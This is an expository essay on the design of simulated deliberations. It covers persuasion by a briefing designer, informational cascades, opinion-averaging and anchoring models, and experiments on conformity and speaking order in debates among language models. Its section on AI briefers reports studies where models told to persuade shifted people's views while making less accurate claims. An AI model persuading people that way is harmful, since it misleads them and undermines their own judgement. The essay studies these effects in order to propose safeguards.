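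The designer benefits because the group's decision changes abruptly at a threshold. If the threshold were 90%, the chance of inclusion would, by the same reasoning, be at most 0.3/0.9, or a third, which is close to the 30% that full information would produce. If the software instead received a share of the reserve equal to the probability that it feels, its average share would be 30% whatever the test, and the designer would gain nothing on average. Signatories who distrust their designer therefore have a reason to prefer high thresholds or graded verdicts. However, a high threshold favours the default, and some questions only have yes-or-no answers.

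The prosecutor's success depends heavily on the assumption that he cannot hide or alter the result. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes this assumption by modeling a central bank whose report is sometimes genuine and sometimes contains whatever a political leader wants. Applied to the prosecutor, this means that with some probability he writes "guilty" whatever the inquiry found, and the judge can't tell when he has. As long as the inquiry is genuine at least four times in seven, he can still obtain convictions 60% of the time by making the genuine inquiries stricter to compensate for the forged ones. Below that level, the judge stops trusting the reports and always acquits. A persuader can therefore succeed even if the reports are only sometimes genuine, and a designer who publishes the briefing program in advance, as signatories would probably demand, is in the strongest position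 to persuade.

### Rival advocates and independent investigation

Suppose the court also has a defence lawyer, who can see the prosecutor's result and then order any further inquiry, again with full disclosure. If the prosecutor's result leads the judge to put the probability of guilt at b, where b is at least one-half, the defence can choose a test that proves guilt with probability of about 2b − 1 and otherwise lowers the judge's estimate to just below one-half. At b = 0.5 she almost never convicts, and at b = 0.75 she convicts half the time.

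The chance of conviction is now lower than b unless b is 1. Since b has to average 0.3, the prosecutor's best plan is an inquiry that reveals the whole truth, which gives him a 30% chance of conviction. Any other inquiry gives him a lower chance.

That result depends on the rival's abilities and interests. If the defence cannot afford tests or cannot examine the same evidence, the prosecutor keeps some of his advantage. Two advocates who both want a conviction provide no check on each other. Gentzkow and Kamenica later studied competition in general and found that it is guaranteed to give people at least as much information as collusion among the advocates only if each advocate can supply any additional available information alone.

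A judge who can investigate for herself needs less help from a rival to the prosecutor. Suppose a correct verdict is worth 1 to her and the effort of learning the truth subtracts 0.1. When she is 50% sure of guilt, investigating raises her chance of being right from 0.5 to 1, which easily outweighs the effort. She will convict without investigating only if she is at least 90% sure. The prosecutor's best inquiry therefore leaves her exactly 90% sure when it points to guilt, and he obtains a conviction a third of the time.

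Even with centuries of time and enormous computing power, participants can investigate only what their environment contains. If the designer left out a letter from the original negotiation, participants can't find it in the simulated archive. If nobody outside has run an experiment on the software, they would need a faithful model of the software to run one themselves. They can check reasoning without limit, but this protects them more against bad arguments than against missing facts.

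### AI systems as briefers and moderators

A designer may well leave the briefing to an AI system that answers participants' questions or moderates their discussion. Research on persuasion by large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to hold written conversations, gives some idea of how much such a system could influence participants.

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, participants rated how much they agreed with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers told each model which opinion to argue for and compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

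Conversation with a model moved people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model, so a briefer that takes questions is likely to have more influence than a document. A month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. The effect of a biased introduction may therefore outlast the session.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points to the models' influence. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing used to train them, but further training and instructions could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of equal size differed by 3.5 points. The most effective of eight instructions, to supply facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

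Hackenburg and colleagues counted 466,769 checkable claims in the conversations. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. This doesn't show that the false claims persuaded people. A model pushed to produce more facts may run out of reliable ones and add doubtful ones, and listeners may be responding to the number of claims. Either way, the combination is bad in a briefer, because participants might take a long list of claims as a sign that the briefing is well supported.

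*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. These persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

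| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among the better informed (5.4 points). In the last experiment, AI systems raised more than three times as much real money for a charity as professional canvassers did.

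Most of the AI system's lead over the debaters seems to have come from volume. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited an AI system to about 51 words per reply and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus roughly 1.7). Limiting length and speed is therefore a plausible safeguard when an AI system moderates a deliberation, though it might be unnecessary if the participants can read, check and answer as fast as the moderator.

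Neither study put two AI advocates in the same conversation, and both instructed the AI to persuade, which a briefer's designer would presumably not do. A well-meaning briefer could still tilt the result by being more thorough on one side. If it offered 25 claims for x and 10 for y, and each claim really moved people 0.3 points toward the side it supported, the imbalance would favour x by 4.5 points. A designer should count the claims on each side, which is easy, but the count is a crude measure because one decisive fact can outweigh twenty minor ones.

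### Who decides what is balanced?

The usual remedy for these effects is balanced briefing. Organisers of Deliberative Polls typically ask an advisory group with members from the competing sides to review the briefing material before participants see it. This works tolerably well when everyone agrees on what the sides are, but in deliberations about "flourishing lives" the participants disagree about that too.

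Suppose the designer has an hour to divide fairly among x (humans only), y (any mind that feels) and z (any agent with preferences). Each of these rules gives equal time to something:

| What gets equal time | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three options | 20 min | 20 min | 20 min |
| Yes and no to "Can a non-human count?" | 30 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Yes and no to "Can something without feelings count?" | 15 min | 15 min | 30 min |
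| Four options, after splitting y into a strict and a loose version | 15 min | 30 min | 15 min |

The designer can give any of the three interpretations half the hour by choosing a rule that sounds impartial. This is like choosing how to group options for a vote, but it affects what people believe before they vote.

The designer could allocate time by the strength of the evidence instead of equally, so that a weak position doesn't get as much time as a strong one. This requires somebody to judge the strength of each case before the deliberation starts, which is a large part of what the signatories wanted to learn from the deliberation. Allocating time by support among the signatories is easier to do and to defend, but it favours whatever they already believed.

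It would be better to let each signatory write the case for its own interpretation. As in the example of the prosecutor and the defence, a rival with full access to the evidence can force the other side to be specific about what it would rather leave vague. This fails for facts that no side wants to mention. Suppose the archive contains a memo showing that the original negotiators regarded "flourishing lives" as decoration and meant it to bind nobody. A, B and C each prefer any of the three interpretations to none, so none of them has a reason to bring up the memo. Even if their briefs were scrupulously fair to one another, the participants would never hear the fourth position, that the phrase settles nothing.

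Participants who can search the whole archive might find the memo themselves, and they could act on it if the rules let anyone add an option to the agenda. The designer could also appoint an investigator, human or AI, whose only job is to look for facts that embarrass every side. Signatories would have to trust the investigator's judgement about what is worth reporting, but they could check the findings against the record.

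If the signatories cannot agree on a balanced briefing, each can approve one it considers fair, and the designer can run the deliberation many times with each briefing and compare the verdicts. If the choice of briefing makes no more difference than chance would, the signatories can stop arguing about minutes. If y wins 80% of the time with B's briefing and 30% with A's, the distance between the two verdict distributions is at least 0.5, and the choice of briefing would do much to determine the verdict. The comparison would not detect the effect of a memo that all three briefings left out.

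## How participants influence one another

Even when the signatories have agreed on a fair agenda and a balanced briefing, participants can copy one another's views once they start to talk. They can also learn from one another, which is the reason for having them deliberate together. Both can end in agreement, and someone who sees only the verdict can't tell whether they learned or copied.

### Informational cascades

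An informational cascade starts when it is reasonable for someone to follow the people before them, whatever their own evidence suggests. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who choose in turn between two options. Each person has a private clue that points to the better option with probability p, and sees earlier people's choices but not their clues. Someone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

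In a deliberation, the clues might be passages from the archive. Suppose each participant has read a different passage about whether the negotiators meant x or y, and each passage is right with probability 0.75. The participants announce their conclusions one after another:

1. The first speaker goes by their own passage, which favours x.
2. If the second speaker's passage also favours x, they say x. If it favours y, the evidence is balanced, and they toss a coin.
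3. Suppose both have said x, and the third speaker's passage favours y. It cancels out the first speaker's passage. But the second speaker probably had a passage for x too, so the odds on x are still 1.4 to 1. The third speaker says x, and would have said x with any passage.
4. The fourth speaker therefore learns nothing from the third, faces the same choice and says x. So does everyone after that.

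If the first two speakers disagree, their passages cancel out and the third speaker is in the same position as the first. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten speakers is about 0.02%. The group settles on the right answer 81% of the time, little better than the 75% that one participant would achieve alone. If 25 participants pooled their passages and went with the majority, they would be right more than 99% of the time.

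The speaking order can therefore decide the verdict. Suppose 70 of 100 participants have passages that favour y and 30 have passages that favour x. If two of the 30 speak first, everyone says x. Even if the order is random, the group ends with x about a quarter of the time.

In this model, letting the best-informed participant speak first wastes everyone else's evidence. If the first speaker's passage is right with probability 0.76 and everyone else's with probability 0.75, all later speakers do best to follow the first, and the group is right 76% of the time. If the first speaker's passage is right with probability 0.74 instead, the second speaker relies on their own passage, later speakers can learn from both, and the group is right about 86% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that the best-informed people should perhaps decide last. They doubt that a group would adopt this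 order spontaneously, but a designer could impose it.

Cascades are also easy to break, because they rest on the evidence of a few early speakers. One public clue, even one slightly weaker than each participant's private evidence, can make people consult their own evidence again. With p at 0.75, the chance that the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade rises from 0.81 to 0.86 if an average of one public clue appears along the way, and to 0.98 if an average of ten do. A designer could provide such clues by releasing archive material at intervals. This would help participants more with what the negotiators meant than with what "flourishing lives" ought to mean.

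Deliberation is less like the model because participants also give reasons. When people can see one another's evidence, a long enough run of opposing evidence will reverse an early lead. Cascades also depend on coarse announcements. The economist In Ho Lee showed in 1991 that people generally converge on the correct action if they can choose from a continuous range, so participants should announce probabilities instead of a plain x or y. But in a group of thousands, nobody can hear everyone's reasons, and participants who rely on a report that most of the others favour y are in a situation similar to the original model.

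### Averaging opinions

Participants who announce numbers can still influence one another in ways that have little to do with evidence. In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the whole group's opinions. The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner used the same rule in a theory of rational consensus, which Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2018), in *Anchoring in Deliberations*, set out as follows. If x_j is participant j's opinion and w_ij is the weight that participant i gives it, then i's next opinion is

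x_i(new) = Σ w_ij x_j,

where the sum covers everyone in the group, including i, and i's weights add up to 1.

Suppose the question is what share of the reserve should go to non-human minds, and A starts at 0, B at 0.5 and C at 1. If everyone weighs all three opinions equally, the group reaches 0.5 after one round and stays there. If everyone gives A half the weight and B and C a quarter each, the group settles at

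½ × 0 + ¼ × 0.5 + ¼ × 1 = 0.375.

A can also gain influence by giving more weight to its own opinion, even if B and C give it no extra weight. Suppose B and C weigh all three opinions equally, but A gives its own opinion a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. B and C keep moving towards A, while A hardly changes its opinion. The group settles at about 0.28, and A's starting opinion has a weight of 62.5% in that result.

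Lehrer and Wagner proved that the group always reaches a consensus if the weights connect everyone, directly or through other people. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad consider this result too strong, because it makes lasting disagreement among rational people impossible. It also means that the group reaches consensus whether or not anybody has a good argument. More rounds only bring the participants closer to a number that their weights and starting opinions already determine. The group can be unanimous at 0.5, 0.375 or 0.28, so a designer can't take unanimity in one run as a sign of convergence, which requires different procedures to lead to the same verdict.

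### Anchoring on the first speaker

Everyone in DeGroot's model updates at the same moment, so speaking order has no effect. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad changed this by having participants speak in turn. In the simplest version, all of them regard one another as equally reliable, and after each speech every listener moves halfway to the speaker's current opinion. If A speaks first, then B, then C, the first round goes like this:

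| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| After A speaks | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| After B speaks | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| After C speaks | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.375 |

With further rounds in the same order, the group settles at 2/7, or about 0.29. If C speaks first and A last, it settles at 5/7, or about 0.71. Each speaker's starting opinion counts twice as much as the next speaker's, so even in a very large group the first speaker accounts for about half of the verdict. The first draw has the same share in Page's Burden of History urn.

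The first speaker has this advantage because everyone else has already been influenced by the time they speak. C's opinion, for example, has moved from 1 to 0.375 before C announces it. Reshuffling the order in later rounds comes too late to undo this, because all three opinions then lie between 0.25 and 0.375, and averaging keeps them within that range.

In *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy compared the effect of speaking first with that of being influential. They simulated groups of 3 to 99 participants who ranked three options, announced their rankings in turn and moved towards what they heard. Each speaker's influence was set at random. After up to five rounds, a majority vote on each pair of options produced a group ranking. Speaking first brought that ranking closer to the speaker's original one by an average of 21.7% of the greatest possible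 distance. Being the most influential member brought it closer by only 2.4%, although in groups of three influence mattered more than speaking first. In groups of 51, the second speaker had an advantage of 10.5% over the last, the third 4.8% and the fourth 1.5%, and position made no difference after that.

The advantage of speaking first depends on how readily people yield to others. When Rafiee Rad and colleagues assumed that listeners never give a speaker more weight than they give themselves, this advantage fell from 21.7% to 4.7% on their main measure of distance. Anchoring also tended to accompany the shift towards rankings that rule out voting cycles, so some of this apparent benefit of discussion may come from deference to whoever spoke first.

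Rafiee Rad and colleagues call their participants fully rational because the participants compute perfectly and change their rankings no more than a compromise requires. That is a limited kind of rationality. In the example with numbers, C could work out that B's announced 0.25 lies halfway between A's 0 and B's original opinion of 0.5. By moving halfway to 0.25 after already moving halfway to 0, C counts A's opinion twice. The models, neither of which includes arguments, show that anchoring can occur without laziness or forgetfulness, but it might disappear if participants kept track of where opinions came from. There is also little evidence of this particular effect in real discussions. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad searched the literature intensively and found only anecdotes and hints.

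One remedy is for everyone to consider all the original opinions at once. Rafiee Rad and colleagues think this is too hard for people, who have limited memories and can't easily avoid being swayed by what they hear. They suggest splitting the participants into small subgroups instead, and conjecture that this would reduce the influence of any one first speaker. In a simulation, though, the designer can collect a written opinion from each participant before anyone speaks and give everyone the full set.

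### Rerunning social history

History happens only once, so it is hard to tell whether a popular opinion won on its merits or had a lucky start. In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts addressed this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running several copies of the same small market in parallel. They offered 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, 48 songs by unknown bands to listen to, rate and download. Some participants chose independently. The rest each belonged to one of eight "worlds" and saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. The first of two such experiments showed the songs in a random arrangement, and the second ranked them by downloads, which made their popularity harder to ignore.

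In both experiments, participants in all eight worlds concentrated their downloads on popular songs more than independent participants did. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between separate samples of independent participants. Both effects were stronger when the list was ranked. The songs that independent listeners liked most rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later cited "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th among independent listeners, first in one world and 40th in another.

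People may care less about consistency in music than in politics, so Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) applied the same design to opinions in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*. They asked equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans about 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. They ran two experiments, with 2,271 and 2,310 participants, and divided each into ten worlds of about 230 people. Participants in eight worlds saw which party had been more likely to agree with a statement so far, while those in the other two did not.

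In the first experiment, this information more than doubled the average gap between the parties. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another, whereas gaps that reflected what each party stands for should have gone the same way in every world. Across all issues and pairs of influenced worlds, the parties swapped sides 49% of the time, about what chance would produce. The split among the first ten people in a world predicted the split among later participants (a correlation of 0.67) much better than the split in the uninfluenced worlds did (0.18).

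Before stating an opinion, participants in the second experiment chose an explanation for their party's position and predicted which party would be more likely to agree, with a chance to win $100. Macy and colleagues expected these tasks to strengthen social influence, but they weakened it, apparently because participants paid more attention to the issue itself. The uninfluenced worlds now predicted the outcome better (0.69) than the first ten people did (0.42). This is encouraging for deliberation, which should also direct attention to the issue, although the parties still switched sides between worlds.

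It is unclear whether such differences would last. Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed the music data and found that the influenced worlds were moving towards the results of independent choice. Macy and colleagues saw no such movement in their data and attribute the difference to the kind of feedback participants received. Someone who downloads an unpopular song raises its count, which makes the next person slightly more likely to choose it. People who see only which side leads get the same signal whether the lead is large or tiny, so it takes a run of dissenters to reverse that signal. Macy and colleagues could not rule out convergence over a much longer period. If participants in a simulation must see how opinion stands, showing exact tallies seems safer than naming only the leading option.

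### When groups exchange arguments

The participants in these experiments never spoke to one another. Discussion might correct an early error or make matters worse. According to the Psychology of Technology Institute's *The Paradox of Polarization* (2019), social scientists have long known that deliberating groups tend to polarize. In group polarization, members adopt a more extreme version of the view they already favoured.

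David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie's *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) describes an experiment with 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. In small groups drawn from a single city, they discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to reach a joint decision on each. Afterwards, even in anonymous answers, people from Boulder were more liberal than before and people from Colorado Springs were more conservative. Views within the groups had become more alike, and the gap between the cities had widened.

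Such a shift can be justified. Suppose each of six people knows two arguments for x and one against, and each argument doubles the odds in its favour. Alone, each person puts the odds on x at 2 to 1, or 67%. If all 18 arguments are different and independent, the group has 12 for x and 6 against, so the odds should rise to 64 to 1, or about 98%. But if everyone knows the same three arguments, they have nothing new to share, so they should stay at 67%. Neighbours who read the same newspapers are probably closer to the second case. Even a flawless discussion will also miss any arguments against x that only people in another city know.

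Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, James Fishkin and Kyu Hahn reached a much more reassuring conclusion about Deliberative Polls in *Deliberative Distortions?*, which appeared in the *British Journal of Political Science*. They analysed 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue, from 21 polls, and looked for three effects:

- homogenization, in which views within a group become more alike;
- polarization, in which the group's average moves towards the nearer extreme;
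- domination, in which the average moves towards the views that socially advantaged members held at the start.

None of these effects was strong or routine. Groups had a faint tendency to homogenize, but their average views moved, if anything, slightly towards the middle and away from the views of the advantaged. Fishkin devised the Deliberative Poll, so he had a stake in the result, but the study covers far more groups than the Colorado study.

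Several design features could explain the difference. Deliberative Polls assign participants to small groups at random, so most groups contain people who disagree. They also provide balanced briefings and trained moderators, who can stop a few people from doing all the talking. Participants don't make a joint decision, and they answer the closing questionnaire confidentially, so they have less reason to give way for the sake of agreement. The Colorado groups were like-minded, had to seek a joint decision, and largely lacked the other safeguards.

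The two formats differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which feature matters most. Mixed membership is a good candidate, because in Druckman and Nelson's experiment, conversation removed framing effects only among people who had encountered conflicting perspectives. A simulated deliberation must produce a verdict, so it needs a joint decision, but the designer can postpone that decision and make it by secret vote.

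The polls are weaker evidence about path dependence than about polarization. Suppose all the groups started in the middle, then half moved 10 points towards one extreme and half moved 10 points towards the other. The average change would be zero, even though the two halves ended 20 points apart. To detect this, researchers would have to measure how far similar groups diverge.

### Faithful or corrected participants

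A faithful model of C would include whatever makes C defer to confident speakers, dislike standing alone or want to be admired. A group of such models would influence one another much as the signatories would, though participants built from language models might also conform in ways that the signatories would not. The designer could remove traits like C's so that popularity had less effect on the verdict. But then the participants would not be quite the people who signed the agreement, and B could fairly ask why a version of B who doesn't care what anyone thinks should interpret B's promises.

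Nobody in the cascade model wants to fit in, and Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that imitation can be entirely rational for people who place no value on conformity. Removing the simulated participants' desire to conform would therefore not prevent such cascades. Changing the procedure can prevent them, for example by having participants record their opinions before anyone speaks and share their evidence as well as their conclusions. A designer should try these measures before altering the participants' character.

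They do less to counter the wish to fit in. Cascades are fragile, but according to Bikhchandani and colleagues, conformity that rests on punishing dissent or on a preference for conforming becomes harder to shift as more people join. In a deliberation that lasts for centuries, an opinion that everyone enforces could outlast every argument against it. The designer could make contributions anonymous, so that participants don't know whom to please or punish. This changes the setting without altering the participants, but it hides useful information about who is speaking. If A has studied neuroscience for thirty years and C hasn't, B is right to take A's views on felt experience more seriously than C's.

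If the designer alters the participants, it is hard to know which traits to remove. A wish for approval may lead C to agree with a confident but foolish participant, but it may also make C listen, keep promises and feel ashamed of a selfish argument. The signatories could decide in advance which of their own traits the designer should weaken, much as Yudkowsky would discard only the influences that people themselves would judge not worth extrapolating. An altered participant is easier to accept as C if C, rather than the designer, chose the changes. But social pressure can affect that choice too, since few people would openly ask to keep their love of status.

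The signatories also have conflicting interests. In the averaging example, A's stubbornness moved the group's answer from 0.5 to 0.28, in A's favour. A might call this trait integrity and refuse to let the designer weaken it, while B and C might call it bias. If A prevailed, B and C would have a reason to become more stubborn before the designer modelled them. If all three gave their own opinions a weight of 0.8, the group would again settle at 0.5, but its disagreements would shrink by only 30% a round. If they weighted all three opinions equally, they would agree after one round.

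## Experiments with groups of language models

The averaging models assume a rule for how participants respond to one another. Researchers can instead watch groups of language models exchange arguments. They can also repeat a question with the same group, changing one part of the procedure, as a designer would want to. These groups are therefore the closest existing test of simulated deliberation, although they talk for a few rounds rather than centuries.

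In a typical experiment, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. Most researchers hope to get better answers to questions with a known solution. Others study how the groups behave, as Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli did in a 2025 paper on the social conventions and collective biases that emerge in populations of models.

### Simultaneous and sequential turns

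Questions about blame, like the question of what "flourishing lives" means, have no answer that anyone can look up. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, took the 1,000 dilemmas that most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict in their own lives and ask whether they behaved badly. Three models (OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) had to blame the writer, the other side, both or neither, or ask for more information.

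A debate ended when the models agreed, or after four rounds. With simultaneous turns, each model gave its first verdict without seeing any other, and in later rounds it read what the others had written in the previous round. With sequential turns, each model also read what earlier speakers had written in that round, so only the first speaker's first verdict was independent. The three models held about 15,000 debates, and another 15,000 included open-weight models.

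With simultaneous turns, the results for each pair were as follows, as shares of all 1,000 dilemmas:

| Pair | Agreed at once | Changed verdict | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | 17.4% |

When Claude and GPT-4.1 disagreed at the start, Claude changed its verdict about five times in six, and GPT-4.1 about one time in eleven.

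Sequential turns affected GPT-4.1 very differently. The two models agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude went first, mostly because GPT-4.1 followed Claude, but only 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 went first. They agreed more often than that when neither could see the other's verdict, so reading GPT-4.1's verdict may sometimes have led Claude to choose a different one.

To separate these tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model in which each possible verdict v has a score:

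score(v) = b(v) + α × own(v) + γ₁ × before(v) + γ₂ × now(v).

Here b(v) combines the participant's general leaning towards v with the details of the dilemma. The term own(v) is 1 if the participant gave v in the previous round and 0 if it didn't, before(v) counts how often v came up in earlier rounds, and now(v) counts how many participants have already given v in the current round. The probability of a verdict is proportional to e raised to its score. The number α therefore measures inertia, and the two γs measure conformity. Each is easier to read as an odds ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the odds of giving v:

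| | Gave v in the previous round | Each v in earlier rounds | Each v earlier in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

If a participant has not yet given a verdict and would otherwise be equally likely to blame the writer or the other side, it is more likely to blame the writer when one speaker has just done so. The probability is 90% (9.20/10.20) for GPT-4.1, 84% for Gemini and 51% for Claude.

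The table also explains why GPT-4.1 appears stubborn when turns are simultaneous and compliant when it speaks second. With simultaneous turns, it always gives a verdict before reading any others, and that verdict then influences it much more than anyone else's. When it speaks second, it has not yet given a verdict, so the one it has just read has the most influence.

In the first round of simultaneous debates between GPT-4.1 and Claude, GPT-4.1 blamed the other side in 79% of dilemmas and Claude did so in 56%, so who ends up blamed depends on which model changes its verdict. When all three models took turns, they agreed on virtually every dilemma, but the order could still affect the verdict, which a designer who looked only at the agreement rate would miss. With GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, over 70% of the debates ended by blaming the other side. That effect disappeared when Claude went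 second.

Even telling a model that it was in a debate could change its verdict. Gemini blamed the other side in about 27% of dilemmas when it answered alone, and in about 51% in the first round of a simultaneous debate, before it had read anything from another participant. The total variation distance between its solo and first-round verdicts was about 0.26, compared with about 0.01 between two solo runs. The other two models changed much less.

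The stated goal of the debate also affected its outcome. The standard instructions prioritized reaching the correct verdict and discouraged changing sides just to agree. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave agreement equal weight, all three models changed their verdicts more often, although GPT-4.1 remained the least flexible. When they told each model to convince its opponent, the share of debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 that ended without agreement rose from 9.4% to 18.4%.

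Models that came to agree also tended to cite more of the same values. A separate model listed up to five values behind each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. In simultaneous debates that moved from disagreement to consensus, the overlap between the two participants' lists rose by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% in debates that never reached consensus. The models may have been persuaded by each other's reasons, but a model that changed sides to conform might also have adopted its partner's justification afterwards. Schwitzgebel suspected something similar of philosophers, who may have chosen principles to fit judgments already shaped by the order of presentation.

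Some models do not conform to earlier verdicts. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its verdict about as rarely as GPT-4.1, but each earlier verdict in the round halved the odds that it would give the same one. The small model Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict more than any other model, yet failed to reach agreement in 28% to 31% of its debates. The effect of speaking order therefore depends on which model plays the participants, so a designer can't assume that a result for one model holds for another.

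Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once, so they can't say how often a particular dilemma would end differently in an identical rerun. The large differences between arrangements are unlikely to be due to chance, since they cover 1,000 dilemmas. It is less certain that these differences would persist in newer models. The researchers call their three main models outdated, and none was a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem at length before answering.

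### The advantage of speaking first

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) isolated the effect of speaking order in groups of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. They formed ten stronger-weaker pairings from seven models and gave each group the same 798 multiple-choice questions. The participants spoke in turn for four rounds, with the stronger model speaking either first or last, and a majority vote on their final answers decided the group's answer.

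The researchers also had each model answer every question alone, to see whose view prevailed in the group. They then looked at the questions, about 45% of the total, on which the solo answers differed and the group ended with one of the two. In the table, an "agreeable" participant had instructions to behave like someone who scores high on agreeableness in a standard personality test, and a "disagreeable" one like someone who scores low.

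| Position and temperament of the stronger model | Its answer prevails | Group is right |
|---|---|---|
| First | 79.84% | 68.78% |
| Last | 58.83% | 66.43% |
| Last and disagreeable | 68.38% | 68.08% |
| Last and disagreeable, with agreeable partners | 71.43% | 67.23% |
| Last and agreeable | 47.76% | 61.30% |

When the stronger model spoke first instead of last, it prevailed in disagreements more often, by 21 percentage points, but the group's accuracy rose by only 2.3 points. The accuracy gain was smaller partly because fewer than half the questions produced such a disagreement, so the 21 points amount to about 9% of all questions. Many of those changes must also have replaced one wrong answer with another, or a right answer with a wrong one. A researcher who measured only accuracy might conclude that order hardly mattered, but the 21-point change is more relevant for questions with no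 agreed answer.

The advantage of speaking first also shrank as the gap in ability between the models grew. Their solo accuracy differed by 21 points on average, and signatories may be more evenly matched. Extrapolating the trend to equally able models gives an advantage of about 29 points, but even the closest pair tested differed by about 8 points overall.

The last speaker in this design is at a disadvantage both because it speaks late and because it faces two copies of one model, which may already agree with each other. The experiment doesn't show how much each factor contributes. The effect isn't confined to old models, since half of the pairings included the fairly recent Gemini 3 Flash.

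Making the stronger model disagreeable recovered a little under half of the influence and most of the accuracy lost when it spoke last. Making its partners agreeable as well increased its influence further but reduced accuracy, probably because the weaker models sometimes had something useful to add. With an agreeable last speaker, the group was right slightly less often than the stronger model alone (62.32%).

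This correction depends on knowing whose influence to increase. Xu and colleagues could identify the stronger model by testing it on questions with known answers. There is no such test for whether A, B or C best understands what the signatories meant by "flourishing lives". If C always speaks last, a designer could make C more stubborn, but too little stubbornness would leave C at a disadvantage and too much would disadvantage A and B. Varying who speaks first from run to run would be simpler and fairer.

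### The advantage of being last on the page

An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found that later answers influenced the result more. In their main tests, ten copies of a model answered a question independently, then each read a list of all the answers and answered again. The researchers changed only the order of the list.

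Putting the correct answers last raised the small model Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on a set of logic puzzles from 41.2% to 64.0%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 87.2% to 90.4%. It also raised the accuracy of a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's output) from 65.2% to 89.6% on questions about geometric shapes. So reasoning before answering doesn't by itself stop the order of what a model reads from affecting its answers.

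Later answers could also outweigh a larger number of earlier ones. In a separate test on a few selected questions, Zhang and colleagues began with 40 answers on one side and added opposing answers after them. About 20 opposing answers were enough to produce a 50% change in the outcome.

The two findings are compatible because the experiments test different effects of order. In the sequential debates of Xu and colleagues, speaking order affects what participants write, since everyone after the first speaker sees earlier answers before writing their own. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the answers already exist, and list order affects only how much weight a reader gives them. A participant could benefit from both effects by speaking first in one round and appearing last in the list in the next.

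Simultaneous turns remove the advantage of speaking first, because nobody reads anything before giving a first answer. The participant listed last still has an advantage, since everyone reads the others' answers in some order. Shuffling the list separately for each reader would stop the same participant from benefiting every time. It probably won't make the group more accurate, because Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between random and fixed orders.

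They proposed a different remedy, sorting the answers by how many participants agree with them and putting the most popular last. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the logic puzzles to 50.0%. This order makes sense if popular answers tend to be right, but in a dispute about values it would give the majority extra influence that no one had agreed to.

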